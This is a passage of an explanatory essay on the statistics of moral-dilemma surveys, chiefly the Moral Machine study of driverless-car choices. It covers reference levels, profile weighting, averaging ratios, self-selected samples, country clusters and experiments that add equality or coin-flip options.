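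They recommend reporting marginal means, which have no reference level, together with one overall test of whether the groups differ. The test fits two models to the same answers, one that gives both groups the same values and one that lets each group have its own. The second model always fits at least as well, and an F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Changing the reference level changes the coefficients in both models but none of their predictions, so it cannot affect the test. If the test finds a difference, the marginal means show where it is. In the example, the groups differ by 0.10 on adults, by 0.10 in the other direction on elders, and not at all on children.

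This problem does not affect the nine headline results of the Moral Machine, because each compares only two levels. Switching the reference from old to young would flip the sign of every country's estimate, so that +0.49 would become −0.49, but would not change how the countries rank by strength of preference. Lists of individual characters have many levels, so comparing countries or kinds of respondent by their values "relative to an adult" could produce a reversal like the one above.

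Marginal means have a limitation too. They depend on the opponents that each character faces, and in a forced choice one character can gain only if another loses. Assume that the survey in the example draws both sides at random from the three ages. The following choices would then produce exactly the marginal means in the table:

| Direct contest | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Child spared against an adult | 70% | 70% |
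| Child spared against an elder | 90% | 90% |
| Adult spared against an elder | 70% | 100% |

In group 1, an adult faces another adult, a child or an elder equally often, so the adult's marginal mean is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.70) ÷ 3 = 0.50. In group 2 it is (0.50 + 0.30 + 1.00) ÷ 3 = 0.60. With these choices, the groups differ only in contests between adults and elders. Other sets of choices would also fit the marginal means, so a researcher who wants to know what respondents think about a particular pair has to look at the answers for that pair.

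### What each character is up against

The size of an AMCE also depends on which pairs the designers allowed. Awad and colleagues said that adding questions with similar groups on both sides would halve most of their character effects. In the published age results, for example, every young group faces an older one, so the AMCE is 2p − 1, where p is the share of questions in which respondents spare the young group.

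Now suppose that half of the young groups face another young group, and half of the older groups face another older group. In those questions the marginal mean is always one half, so the averages become:

young groups: ½ × p + ½ × ½

older groups: ½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½

AMCE: ½ × (2p − 1)

With p = 0.745, respondents would spare 62.25 percent of the young groups and 37.75 percent of the older ones. The AMCE would be 0.245 instead of 0.49, even though every respondent would answer every question as before.

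Ganter proves a general version for surveys that draw each side's level independently from k equally likely options. The AMCE is then 1 − 1/k times the effect in questions where the two sides differ. The multiplier is one half for two levels, two thirds for three and 0.95 for twenty. So a survey that uses two age groups tends to produce smaller AMCEs than one that uses many, because its two sides match more often.

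Other effects rise when the added questions remove a competing reason. Suppose a respondent decides by age and looks at the crossing signal only when the ages match. The signal never affects this person's choices in the original age questions, where the ages differ, but it decides all of them in the added questions, where the ages match. This probably explains why Awad and colleagues expected the effects of law, staying on course and being a pedestrian to grow. They expected no change in the effect of numbers because they added no questions of that type.

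The team defended the original rule by pointing out that a test of numbers needs a larger group and a smaller one. For age, "young" can simply mean the younger of the two groups, so the test doesn't need a choice between two equally old groups. They conceded that this reasoning doesn't apply to gender or species, since a car could easily face a choice between two groups of men. In their view, the rule limits the estimates to situations that follow it but does not bias them. The rule also keeps the nine effects comparable, because the published effects for law and for passengers also come only from direct choices between opposites.

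### Why a girl scores only 0.15

Respondents' preference for the young looks strong in the age questions, at 0.49, and weak in the list of characters, where a girl scores only 0.15 more than an adult. Awad and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two calculations differ in several ways that would produce a gap.

The value of 0.49 compares a young group facing an older group with an older group facing a young one, so both sides of the question change at once. The girl's value changes only one side, by comparing a lone girl with a lone adult when each faces a randomly generated group. If a girl wins 74.5 percent of her contests with an adult, the first method gives 74.5 − 25.5 = 49 points. In the second, an adult facing another adult wins half the time, so replacing the first adult with a girl adds only 74.5 − 50 = 24.5 points.

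The value falls further because the opponents are often larger groups. When an adult has almost no chance of being saved, a girl's chance in the same position is only slightly higher. The table below uses the logistic formula for the value-of-life coefficient to show the size of this effect. A girl's coefficient is 1.07 higher than an adult's, which gives her a 74.5 percent chance of being saved when the choice is between the two of them. The opponents' values are invented.

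| Opponent's value above one adult | Chance of sparing a lone adult | Chance of sparing a lone girl | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 74.5% | 24.5 points |
| 1 | 26.9% | 51.8% | 24.9 points |
| 2 | 11.9% | 28.3% | 16.4 points |
| 3 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5.1% | 3.3 points |

If the five kinds of opponent were equally common, the girl's average advantage would be about 15 points. This is close to the published 0.15 only by coincidence, since other invented values would have given a different average. But the table shows that a girl can score 0.15 in one part of the survey and belong to a side that scores 0.49 in another, even though respondents value her the same in both.

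The age questions also include wider contrasts, such as five children against five elderly people. The girl's value comes from single characters and uses an adult as the reference. Neither calculation isolates the choice between one child and one adult, so an official could not use either number to tell how strongly the public would favour the child.

### How common each profile is

Even when two opponents are clearly defined, an AMCE averages over everything else about them. It can be written as a weighted sum:

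AMCE = sum over all situations of (effect in that situation × share of that situation in the survey)

The effects come from respondents' answers, but the designers set the shares that make up the profile distribution. In the Moral Machine's species questions, the site picks each human from 18 kinds with equal probability, so on average one in nine is a doctor and one in eighteen is a criminal. At real crossings, far fewer pedestrians are doctors, and probably fewer are recognisable criminals. In the list of characters, criminals score lower than dogs, so a survey with fewer criminals would probably show a stronger preference for humans over pets. A survey with fewer doctors, babies and pregnant women, who all score high, might show a weaker one. The published 0.58 is not enough to work out the net change.

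In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, the political scientists de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai measured how much such weights can matter by reanalysing an experiment by Ono and Burden. In that experiment, 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates for president or Congress. The candidates had 13 features, and each level of a feature was equally likely to appear. In races for Congress, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by a negligible 0.09 percentage points.

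Equal probabilities had produced some odd politicians, however. Two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights. Among the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues classified, one supported abortion rights and two were neutral. The researchers therefore weighted the profiles to resemble members of the Congress that sat from 2017 to 2019:

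| Profiles in the average | Effect of being a woman, races for Congress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | −0.09 points | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Resembling real Republicans | −1.98 points | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Resembling real Democrats | +5.69 points | 4.13 to 7.25 |

So an effect near zero hid a disadvantage for women who resembled real Republicans and a larger advantage for women who resembled real Democrats. In presidential races, the same weights made little difference, and women were at a disadvantage throughout. Weights change a feature's average effect only if the survey's mix of profiles differs from the real one and the feature's effect varies with the other features. In the presidential races, the effect of being a woman hardly varied.

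The narrow intervals for the two realistic mixes deserve some caution because they come from simulations rather than new respondents. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers, treated it as true, and simulated the experiment with different profiles. When they reweighted the original answers directly, the effects had the same directions but much wider intervals. For presidential and congressional races together, the intervals for both parties included zero. The original survey had too few realistic candidates to support a precise estimate about them, which is a good reason to choose the profile distribution before collecting the data. About 88 percent of the conjoint articles that De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed made all levels equally likely, and fewer than 4 percent of studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

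Researchers can weight candidate profiles using a list of legislators, but they have no such list for moral dilemmas, because hardly any real accident offers a clean choice between two known groups. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers without such a list try several plausible mixes and report how far the estimate moves. The Moral Machine team went some way towards this by calculating the effects separately for passengers and pedestrians, for lawful and unlawful crossing, and for staying and swerving. A reader with a particular mix in mind could weight those effects to match, but only for one of these features at a time.

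### Averages of ratios

Some surveys ask for an exchange rate instead of a choice, such as how many adults' lives a respondent considers equal in value to one child's. Some studies also fit exchange rates to the choices of AI models. The reference level for these ratios can change the conclusion even if every answer is perfectly precise.

Suppose Ana considers one child equal to four adults, and Ben considers one child equal to a quarter of an adult. If an adult is the reference, the average value of a child is (4 + ¼) ÷ 2 = 2.125 adults, so a child seems to be worth more than twice as much as an adult. If a child is the reference, the same views make an adult equal to a quarter of a child for Ana and four children for Ben. The average value of an adult is then 2.125 children, so an adult seems to be worth more than twice as much as a child.

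The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, causes this contradiction because it treats ratios above and below 1 unequally. Ana's 4 is 3 above 1, while Ben's ¼ is only ¾ below it, although each favours one side by a factor of four. The larger number dominates the average whichever unit the researchers choose. The two averages are consistent only if everyone gives the same ratio, so disagreement alone inflates the value of whatever is being valued.

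The geometric mean avoids this. For n people, it is the nth root of the product of their ratios. For Ana and Ben it is √(4 × ¼) = 1 adult per child, and √(¼ × 4) = 1 child per adult. The results always agree because inverting every ratio also inverts the geometric mean. Taking a geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the ratios. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so changing the unit shifts the zero point but leaves the differences between values unchanged.

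The geometric mean also limits the influence of extreme answers. If 99 people consider a child equal to one adult and one person says 1,000 adults, the arithmetic mean is about 11 adults per child, while the geometric mean is about 1.07.

A consistent average is not necessarily the right one, though. Suppose that Ben moderates his view and considers a child equal to half an adult, while Ana still says four. There are at least four ways to combine their answers:

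| Method | Adults per child |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of adults per child | 2.25 |
| Geometric mean | 1.41 |
| Each person divides 100 points between a child and an adult, and the points are added | 1.31 |
| Arithmetic mean of children per adult, turned upside down | 0.89 |

The last method even puts the adult above the child. A ratio describes only how one person values a child relative to an adult. It gives no common unit for comparing two people's concern, so each method has to assume something about how Ana's values compare with Ben's. Averaging adults per child assumes that Ana and Ben value an adult equally, which means Ana cares far more about a child than Ben does and her answer dominates. Averaging children per adult assumes instead that they value a child equally. Dividing points assumes that both have the same total concern to distribute, and its result can change when the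 survey adds a third item, such as a dog, that takes points from the other two.

Using the geometric mean does not require assuming that Ana and Ben value any item equally. If Ana's concern for everyone doubled, her ratio would stay at four and the mean would not change. But it does mean treating equal proportional disagreements as equally important, so one person's factor of four in favour of the child exactly cancels another's factor of four in favour of the adult. Someone who thinks that people with more intense concerns deserve more weight would reject that assumption, and the survey answers cannot settle the dispute.

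The geometric mean also fails if a respondent refuses to trade. Someone who would sacrifice any number of dogs to save one child has an infinite exchange rate, and one such answer makes both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of dogs per child infinite. The median, or middle answer, stays finite as long as fewer than half the respondents answer this way. With an odd number of respondents, it also gives equivalent results in dogs per child and children per dog.

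## Who answers large online surveys, and how much it matters

The standard error of the Moral Machine's age effect (0.49) is only 0.0008, but it would be about as small if every visitor were a 25-year-old man. It doesn't account for any difference between people who visited the site and people who didn't, which could be many times larger.

### Who visited the site

Respondents in Awad and colleagues' study selected themselves by visiting a website, which people could play like a game and which let them share a summary of their choices with friends. Awad and colleagues added an optional survey four months after the launch, and it is their main source of information about the visitors. They analysed the answers of 492,921 people who filled it in, about a fifth of all visitors. About 70 percent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

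The team argues that these visitors resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will probably buy driverless cars first. If those buyers are the "population of interest", the sample may need no correction. But this assumes that 28 percent of them are women, which the team concedes is hard to verify. Early buyers are also a narrow population for this question, because anyone who crosses a road could be hit by such a car, including elderly people who will never buy one.

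A lopsided sample distorts an average only as far as the over-represented group answers differently from everyone else:

error = (group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (difference between its answers and the others')

For example, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, with a regression coefficient of 0.06 when other characteristics were held constant. The paper calls this "0.06 percentage point", but the coefficient describes a yes-or-no choice, so it must mean six percentage points. Men are about 71 percent of the visitors who gave their sex as male or female, 21 points above an even split. This lowers the share of choices that spare women by 0.21 × 6, or about 1.3 points. Correcting for it would raise that share from 56 to about 57 percent, and the AMCE from 0.12 to about 0.15.

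Awad and colleagues related all nine effects to respondents' age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and every coefficient was below 0.1. When they compared opposite groups, such as the most and least religious quarters of respondents, both groups leaned the same way on all nine effects. So the respondents' youth, sex and education probably don't distort the averages much by themselves. The larger risk comes from traits the survey did not measure, such as whatever motivates someone to spend ten minutes on a survey about fatal car crashes.

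### Reweighting the American visitors

For the United States, the team corrected for four characteristics at once through post-stratification. They sorted survey-takers by age (six levels), sex (two), income (five) and education (five), which gives 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells. They did the same with 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Each visitor then received a weight:

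weight = cell's share of the census data ÷ cell's share of the visitors

If women over 65 with a high-school diploma and a low income were 1 percent of the population but 0.1 percent of the visitors, each of their answers would count ten times. The Moral Machine had visitors from 280 of the 300 demographic groups. The team dropped the other 20, which made up less than 4 percent of the census records.

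The weights made little difference to most effects, and the five strongest kept their order. The team reports that every effect kept its direction and rank except the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers, so its direction, rank or both must have changed.

Post-stratification assumes that the visitors in each cell resemble the people in that cell who never visited, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose that in every cell, visitors spare the young in 74.5 percent of choices and non-visitors would do so in 65 percent. Reweighting would leave the AMCE at 0.49, because it only changes how much each visitor's answers count. The population's AMCE would be close to 0.30, since nearly everyone is a non-visitor. So if reweighting barely changes the result, that rules out a large error from the four measured characteristics, at least among Americans who took the survey.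 Awad and colleagues did not reweight the results for the other 129 countries in their cross-country analysis.

### Comparing visitors with other visitors

The team also split its data to check whether the averages held. The effects were similar at every position in a session, on both sides of the screen and in first sessions alone. They were larger among visitors who opened the written descriptions, and in one case the order of the effects also changed for this group.

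Using a phone could also have affected people's answers, because the small screen showed only one outcome at a time and made the characters harder to recognise. Some of the nine effects differed in size between phones and desktop computers, but all kept the same direction and order. The team shows these comparisons in charts and describes the differences only in words, such as "not very large".

The comparison between survey-takers and the full data comes closest to a test of self-selection. Survey-takers volunteered twice, once to play and once to answer questions about themselves. If eagerness to take part went along with unusual moral views, their averages should differ from those in the full data. But the effects had the same direction and order, and similar sizes. This is mildly reassuring, but all these checks compare people who chose to visit the site with others who did, so none could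 detect a view that visitors share and other people don't.

### Three averages for one world

Even with a perfect sample from every country, the world average depends on how much weight each country is given. Awad and colleagues describe three options. Counting every decision once, as the published results do, gives most weight to countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Weighting countries equally makes Luxembourg count as much as China. Weighting them by population makes China and India dominate.

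Three imaginary countries illustrate how much these choices can change the result. Their age effects are between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, as in most real countries.

| Country | Respondents | Population | Age effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 300 million | 0.45 |
| B | 20,000 | 1,400 million | 0.40 |
| C | 5,000 | 1 million | 0.60 |

Counting every respondent once gives an average of 0.45, because almost all of them live in country A. Weighting countries equally gives 0.48, and weighting them by population gives 0.41. Changing only the weights therefore moves the average by up to 0.07, about ninety times the published standard error.

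The three averages describe a typical visitor, a typical country and a typical person. Only the last counts the world's people equally, but it also depends most on the assumption that, say, Indians who played the game resemble the far larger number who didn't. Awad and colleagues consider each option "both justifiable and open to criticism". They chose the first for their headline results, so "the world" in those results means the site's visitors, in whatever proportions they arrived.

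### How much 100 people can tell about a country

An official in one country would care more about the national average, and there random error returns. The team analysed countries with at least 100 respondents. Each complete session has two age questions, so 100 people supply about 200 choices. If they spare the young in 74.5 percent of them, the standard error of that share is

√(0.745 × 0.255 ÷ 200) = 0.031

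The AMCE is twice the share minus one, so its standard error is twice the share's, or about 0.06. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.61, which is wider than the range that contains most countries.

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because two answers from one person provide less information than answers from two people. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.3, to 0.07. A country would need about 4,900 respondents for a standard error of 0.01. The country with the most respondents, 448,125, would have a standard error of about 0.001.

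Small countries also tend to fill both ends of any ranking, because chance moves them furthest. Statisticians often deal with this by pulling each estimate toward the overall average, and pulling harder where the sample is small. Suppose true age effects vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a country with 100 respondents, the fraction of the observed deviation that is likely to be real is

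0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.07²) = 0.34

If the measured effect in such a country were 0.60 and the average were 0.49, the best estimate would be about 0.53. For the largest country, the correction would be negligible. Researchers who judge a language model against a country's averages need the same correction, or they may penalise the model for failing to match noise.

### The three country clusters

The best-known result from the national averages is a division of 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. Compared with the others, Eastern countries had a weaker preference for the young, and Southern countries had a weaker preference for humans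 over pets and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. Preferences for pedestrians and for people who obey the signal were about the same in all three. Other researchers have adopted the labels, including Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), who compared Eastern, Southern and Western countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*.

To find the clusters, Awad and colleagues described each country by its nine AMCEs, rescaled so that all nine had the same spread across countries. They started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose combination added least to the variation within groups. These merges form a tree, and the three clusters are its main branches.

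This procedure gives a country with 101 respondents the same weight as one with 448,125. Two countries with 100 respondents each and identical preferences would typically differ by about 0.10 on the age effect by chance alone, which is half the range within which most countries fall. The rescaling adds to the problem by giving small effects as much influence on the clusters as large ones. For example, the preference for staying on course, which varies only from about 0 to 0.09 between countries, counts as much as the preference for humans over pets, which varies from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 100 respondents judging 12 scenarios each, the standard error of the preference for staying on course is about 0.03, a third of its range.

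As one of several checks, the team compared its merging rule with three alternatives on two standard measures of how compact and well separated the clusters are. K-means, another clustering method, did better on the first measure. A rule based on average distances did better on the second whenever there were fewer than ten clusters. So the chosen rule was not the best on either measure for a division into three, although it did better than some alternatives on the first measure and for larger numbers of clusters on the second.

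The team also divided its tree into nine groups of countries and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by culture. Labelling each group with its most common region gives 59 percent of countries the right label, or 54 percent if each region can be used only once. Both figures are far above those from 1,000 random groupings, so the Moral Machine data clearly contain information about culture. But random groupings are easy to beat, and some of the nine groups are surprising. Brazil is grouped with Russia, Poland and Ukraine, and Vietnam and Tunisia are grouped with the United Kingdom and the United States.

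In a further check on whether the site's language had shaped the clusters, visitors who had opened the written descriptions were excluded. The clusters stayed nearly the same, with small changes mainly among countries linked to France. A more direct test of the effect of small samples would be to draw new random sets of respondents from each country's data many times, rebuild the tree each time, and count how often each country changes cluster. The broad regional pattern would probably survive because it rests on many countries, but the place of a single country with a few hundred respondents is much less certain.

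### Similarity to the United States

Awad and colleagues also argue that the national averages are trustworthy because they agree with outside data. For 72 countries, they compared distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences with cultural distance based on the World Values Survey. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographic distance together explained 18 percent of the variation in moral distance.

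Random error usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger. But distances can't be negative, so errors in the nine effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the error in each effect is half as large as the spread between countries. A country with exactly American preferences would then appear about √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5 units away, on a scale where the most distant countries are about 6 units away. If countries that are culturally far from the United States also tended to have fewer visitors, their larger errors would create some correlation by themselves. Repeating the analysis with only the well-sampled countries would show how much.

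An error that all countries share would also not show up in the correlation. If self-selection raised the age effect by 0.1 everywhere, every country's distance from the United States would stay the same, and so would the correlation of 0.49. The result is therefore better evidence for comparisons between countries than for the level of any one average.

Self-selection can also create a correlation between survey answers and outside data. Across 98 countries, income inequality had a correlation of 0.41 with the strength of the preference for sparing high-status people. Living with inequality may make people more accepting of it, but Awad and colleagues point out that wealthy people may also be over-represented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries. In that case, part of the correlation would reflect who visits the site in each country, not what the country's people think.

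### The same website, with trolleys

The Moral Machine team later used the site to study the traditional trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, who each responded to three versions. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person into the boxcar's path to save the five.

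Averaged over countries, 81 percent of respondents would sacrifice the one in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the sizes of the gaps varied. To tell real variation from noise, the team plotted each country's result against its number of respondents, which was at least 200. For the gap between Switch and Loop, countries with few respondents were widely scattered while those with many were close together, as one would expect if the gap were much the same everywhere and small samples caused most of the scatter. For the gap between Loop and Footbridge, countries with many respondents also differed, so those differences are probably real. The same plot would be useful for each of the nine effects in the driverless-car data.

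We can learn little about self-selection from the agreement between the two Moral Machine studies, because their visitors were so alike. Of the roughly 20,000 people in the trolley study who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent were college-educated. Awad and colleagues review better evidence from earlier work. Ahlenius and Tännsjö questioned random samples of about 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia, and also found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop. In the Many Labs 2 project, the difference was in the same direction in 17 of the 19 countries.

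Acceptance rates depend more on who answers than the ranking of scenarios does. Half of the website's visitors would push the person off the footbridge, and the team thinks this may be partly because the visitors are young. Other research has found rising acceptance of such sacrifices, reaching about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. A sample with a normal share of older people might therefore give a lower figure but still rank the three versions in the same order.

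### A representative survey in Sweden

For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues invited 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg survey panel to answer dilemmas about driverless cars in spring 2017. Those invited were chosen to reflect the Swedish population's mix of sex, age and education. Of these, 1,317 answered at least one question, and together they made 12,815 decisions. Their average age was 49, the same as that of Swedish adults, and 54 percent were men. These people also chose to join the panel and answer its surveys, but they did not seek out a game about driverless cars.

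In the survey's scenario, a rock falls in front of a driverless car. The car can either stay on course and hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent made ten choices, each involving one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, adults crossing on a red light, or ten-year-old children crossing legally.

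| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them | Passengers equal in value to one additional pedestrian | Passengers equal in value to a lone pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Children crossing legally | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 |

The third column is the basis for the finding that Swedes value passengers and pedestrians equally. For adults crossing legally, the exchange rate is 1.05 passengers per pedestrian, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.17. But this applies only to each *additional* person. In the statistical model behind it, each dead passenger lowers an outcome's score by 1.87, each dead pedestrian lowers it by 1.97, and staying on course raises it by 6.21. With one pedestrian on the road, the two outcomes have equal scores when

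6.21 − 1.87 × passengers = −1.97

which gives about 4.4 passengers. So the average respondent would let four passengers die to avoid swerving into one pedestrian.

In Habla and colleagues' survey, staying on course always saved the pedestrians, so the 6.21 could reflect either concern for pedestrians or reluctance to have the car swerve. The Moral Machine tested the two separately and found small effects for both, 0.10 for pedestrians and 0.06 for staying on course. If the effects add up, its visitors would spare pedestrians about 58 percent of the time when this required no swerve. Even with both effects near the top of their range across countries, the figure would be about 65 percent, well below the 78 percent in Sweden. The two surveys disagree most on this effect, which also changed most when the Moral Machine team reweighted its American visitors.

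On other questions, the surveys agree in direction and differ less in size. When one group was larger, Swedes saved it in 67 percent of choices about adults crossing legally, compared with 76 percent on the Moral Machine. Both samples gave less protection to pedestrians who ignored the signal and more to the young. In Sweden, crossing on red lowered support for sparing the pedestrians by 0.82 in log-odds, the scale used for value-of-life coefficients, and replacing adults with children raised it by the same amount. The Moral Machine's results correspond to about 0.73 for obeying the signal and 1.07 for youth. The larger figure for youth may simply reflect the wider age contrasts in its questions.

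Random error explains little of this disagreement. The first Swedish group had 445 people, so even if each person's ten answers were so alike that they counted as one, the standard error of the 78 percent would be only about two points. The samples may explain part of the disagreement, but the questions differed too. The Swedes compared only numbers of people, shown in a table, while Moral Machine visitors saw pictures of up to ten characters who could differ in several ways. Researchers would have to ask both kinds of respondent the same questions to isolate the effect of the sample.

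One Swedish result is more directly relevant to self-selection. About 36 percent of respondents had heard of such dilemmas before, and they were slightly less likely than others to save the larger group (odds ratio 0.86). Sex, age, income and education made no significant difference. Familiarity with the topic is only a rough proxy for the curiosity that brings people to a website, but the result suggests that interested people differ modestly from others on this question.

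Because each person made ten choices, the Swedish survey also shows how many people hold a view, which the Moral Machine's averages do not. When the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, 53 percent of respondents spared them every time, whatever the numbers, and 8 percent spared the passengers every time. Two thirds of choices saved the larger group, but only 24 percent of respondents saved it whenever there was one.

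## Experiments that change the question format

Every visitor to the Moral Machine was asked which group should die, so people who thought a car should ignore sex and age could not say so. A better sample would not have fixed this. Bigman and Gray tested how much the missing option matters by offering it to some people.

### Adding an equality option

In April 2019, a survey recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. It excluded 647 who failed attention checks, leaving 2,352. Everyone answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine feature except species. A random half had to pick a side, while the others could also choose equal treatment. On age, for example, the second group could say that self-driving cars should "kill children and save elderly people", "kill elderly people and save children",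 or "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

About 80 percent chose equality on age and 97.9 percent on sex. Equality was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

When Bigman and Gray made people pick a side, 87.7 percent saved women over men. They say that their forced choices closely match the Moral Machine's results. The directions do match, but Moral Machine visitors spared women in only about 56 percent of choices, probably because the crossing signal and the car's course also vary there and often determine the choice, while Bigman and Gray's question mentions only sex. When people could ask for equal treatment, at most 2 percent of answers favoured women.

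In another of their experiments, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether it would have to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, sex and status. Nearly 90 percent chose the first car. But respondents could not choose among age, sex and status separately, so someone who wanted cars to favour children and ignore status would probably have rejected the second car too.

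Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. In their view, the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad and colleagues answered that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for example by always deciding by the crossing signal. If millions had done so, the survey would have shown no preference based on age.

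As a rough check on this argument, suppose that 80 percent of visitors ignored age and the rest always spared the young. The AMCE for age would then be 0.20, but the published figure is 0.49. Either the site's visitors cared much more about age than Bigman and Gray's respondents did, or many people who want equal treatment still save the young when they have to choose.

The answers about sex show that most people hold both views. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question, so the two groups should have similar opinions. If 87.7 percent would save women when forced to choose and 97.9 percent prefer equality when it is an option, then at least 87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6 percent would give both answers, apart from sampling error.

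The team's criticism of the wording is stronger. Both unequal answers contain the word "kill" but the equal one doesn't, which makes equality sound attractive. The team suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the equal answer just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had already tried an intermediate wording with 843 Americans, in which the equal answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that this wording reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

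Some of that drop may come from the sample, which was a convenience sample of 843 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Even so, 92.6 percent wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8 percent wanted them to ignore fitness, and 84.7 percent wanted them to ignore social status. The crossing signal was the exception, as 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

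### What the sliders add

The team also pointed to the nine sliders that visitors could adjust after a session. The midpoint of each meant equal treatment, and no label mentioned killing. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians were strong in both the choices and the slider settings. For the four preferences that were weak in the choices (staying on course, pedestrians, fit people and women), the most common setting was equal treatment. Only the preference for high status did not carry over to the sliders.

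The agreement between slider settings and choices is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the site had preset each slider to match the visitor's own choices. People tend to leave a preset value alone or adjust it too little, so the settings would have resembled the choices even among visitors with no firm view. More than 99 percent moved at least one slider, but only about a third (190,862 people) moved the least-used one.

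Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider using only the visitors who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This excludes visitors who ignored a slider, but not those who moved it slightly from a position that already favoured the young. Starting the sliders at the midpoint for some visitors would have shown how much the preset affected the answers. The status result is the most convincing of the nine because it went against the preset.

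The sliders and Bigman and Gray's questions give similar results on most features. Both show broad support for saving more lives and little support for cars favouring women, fit people or executives. The results clearly differ on age. They also clearly differ on the crossing signal, but only with Bigman and Gray's original wording.

### What equal treatment would tell a car to do

"Equally" is also vague. If a car is heading for a woman and can only swerve into a man, one of them will die, and a preference for treating them equally doesn't settle which. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the word, which Bigman had used in earlier work, with three rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

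In this experiment, 102 people considered three pairs of potential victims: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different rule as the alternative to choosing a victim. In the alternating version, the impartial answer mentions both killings, which removes the advantage that the Moral Machine team complained about.

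| Impartial answer on offer | Respondents | Chose it on sex | Chose it on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat lives equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific rule (average of three) | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

On sex, nearly everyone still preferred an impartial rule. On age, the majority reversed, and people chose to save the child in 58.8 percent of answers. The small sample cannot explain this, because the standard error would be only about five points even if each person's three answers on age counted as one. But the samples and scenarios also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole change.

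Staying on course was the most popular rule (76 percent), ahead of choosing at random (67 percent) and alternating (61 percent). Paulo and colleagues suggest that staying on course appeals because nobody has to decide to kill. If so, some people may have picked it out of reluctance to swerve rather than a wish to be impartial.

### Letting people flip a coin

A survey can also let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a single kidney, describing each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

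| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | none |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The group that had to choose gave the more popular patient 83 percent of its votes, and neither way of handling the other group's coin flips matches that figure. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77 percent, and leaving the flips out gives 89 percent. Analysts often use the first method because they assume that an undecided person sees the two options as about equal. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods statistically, although their test treats a person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 people.

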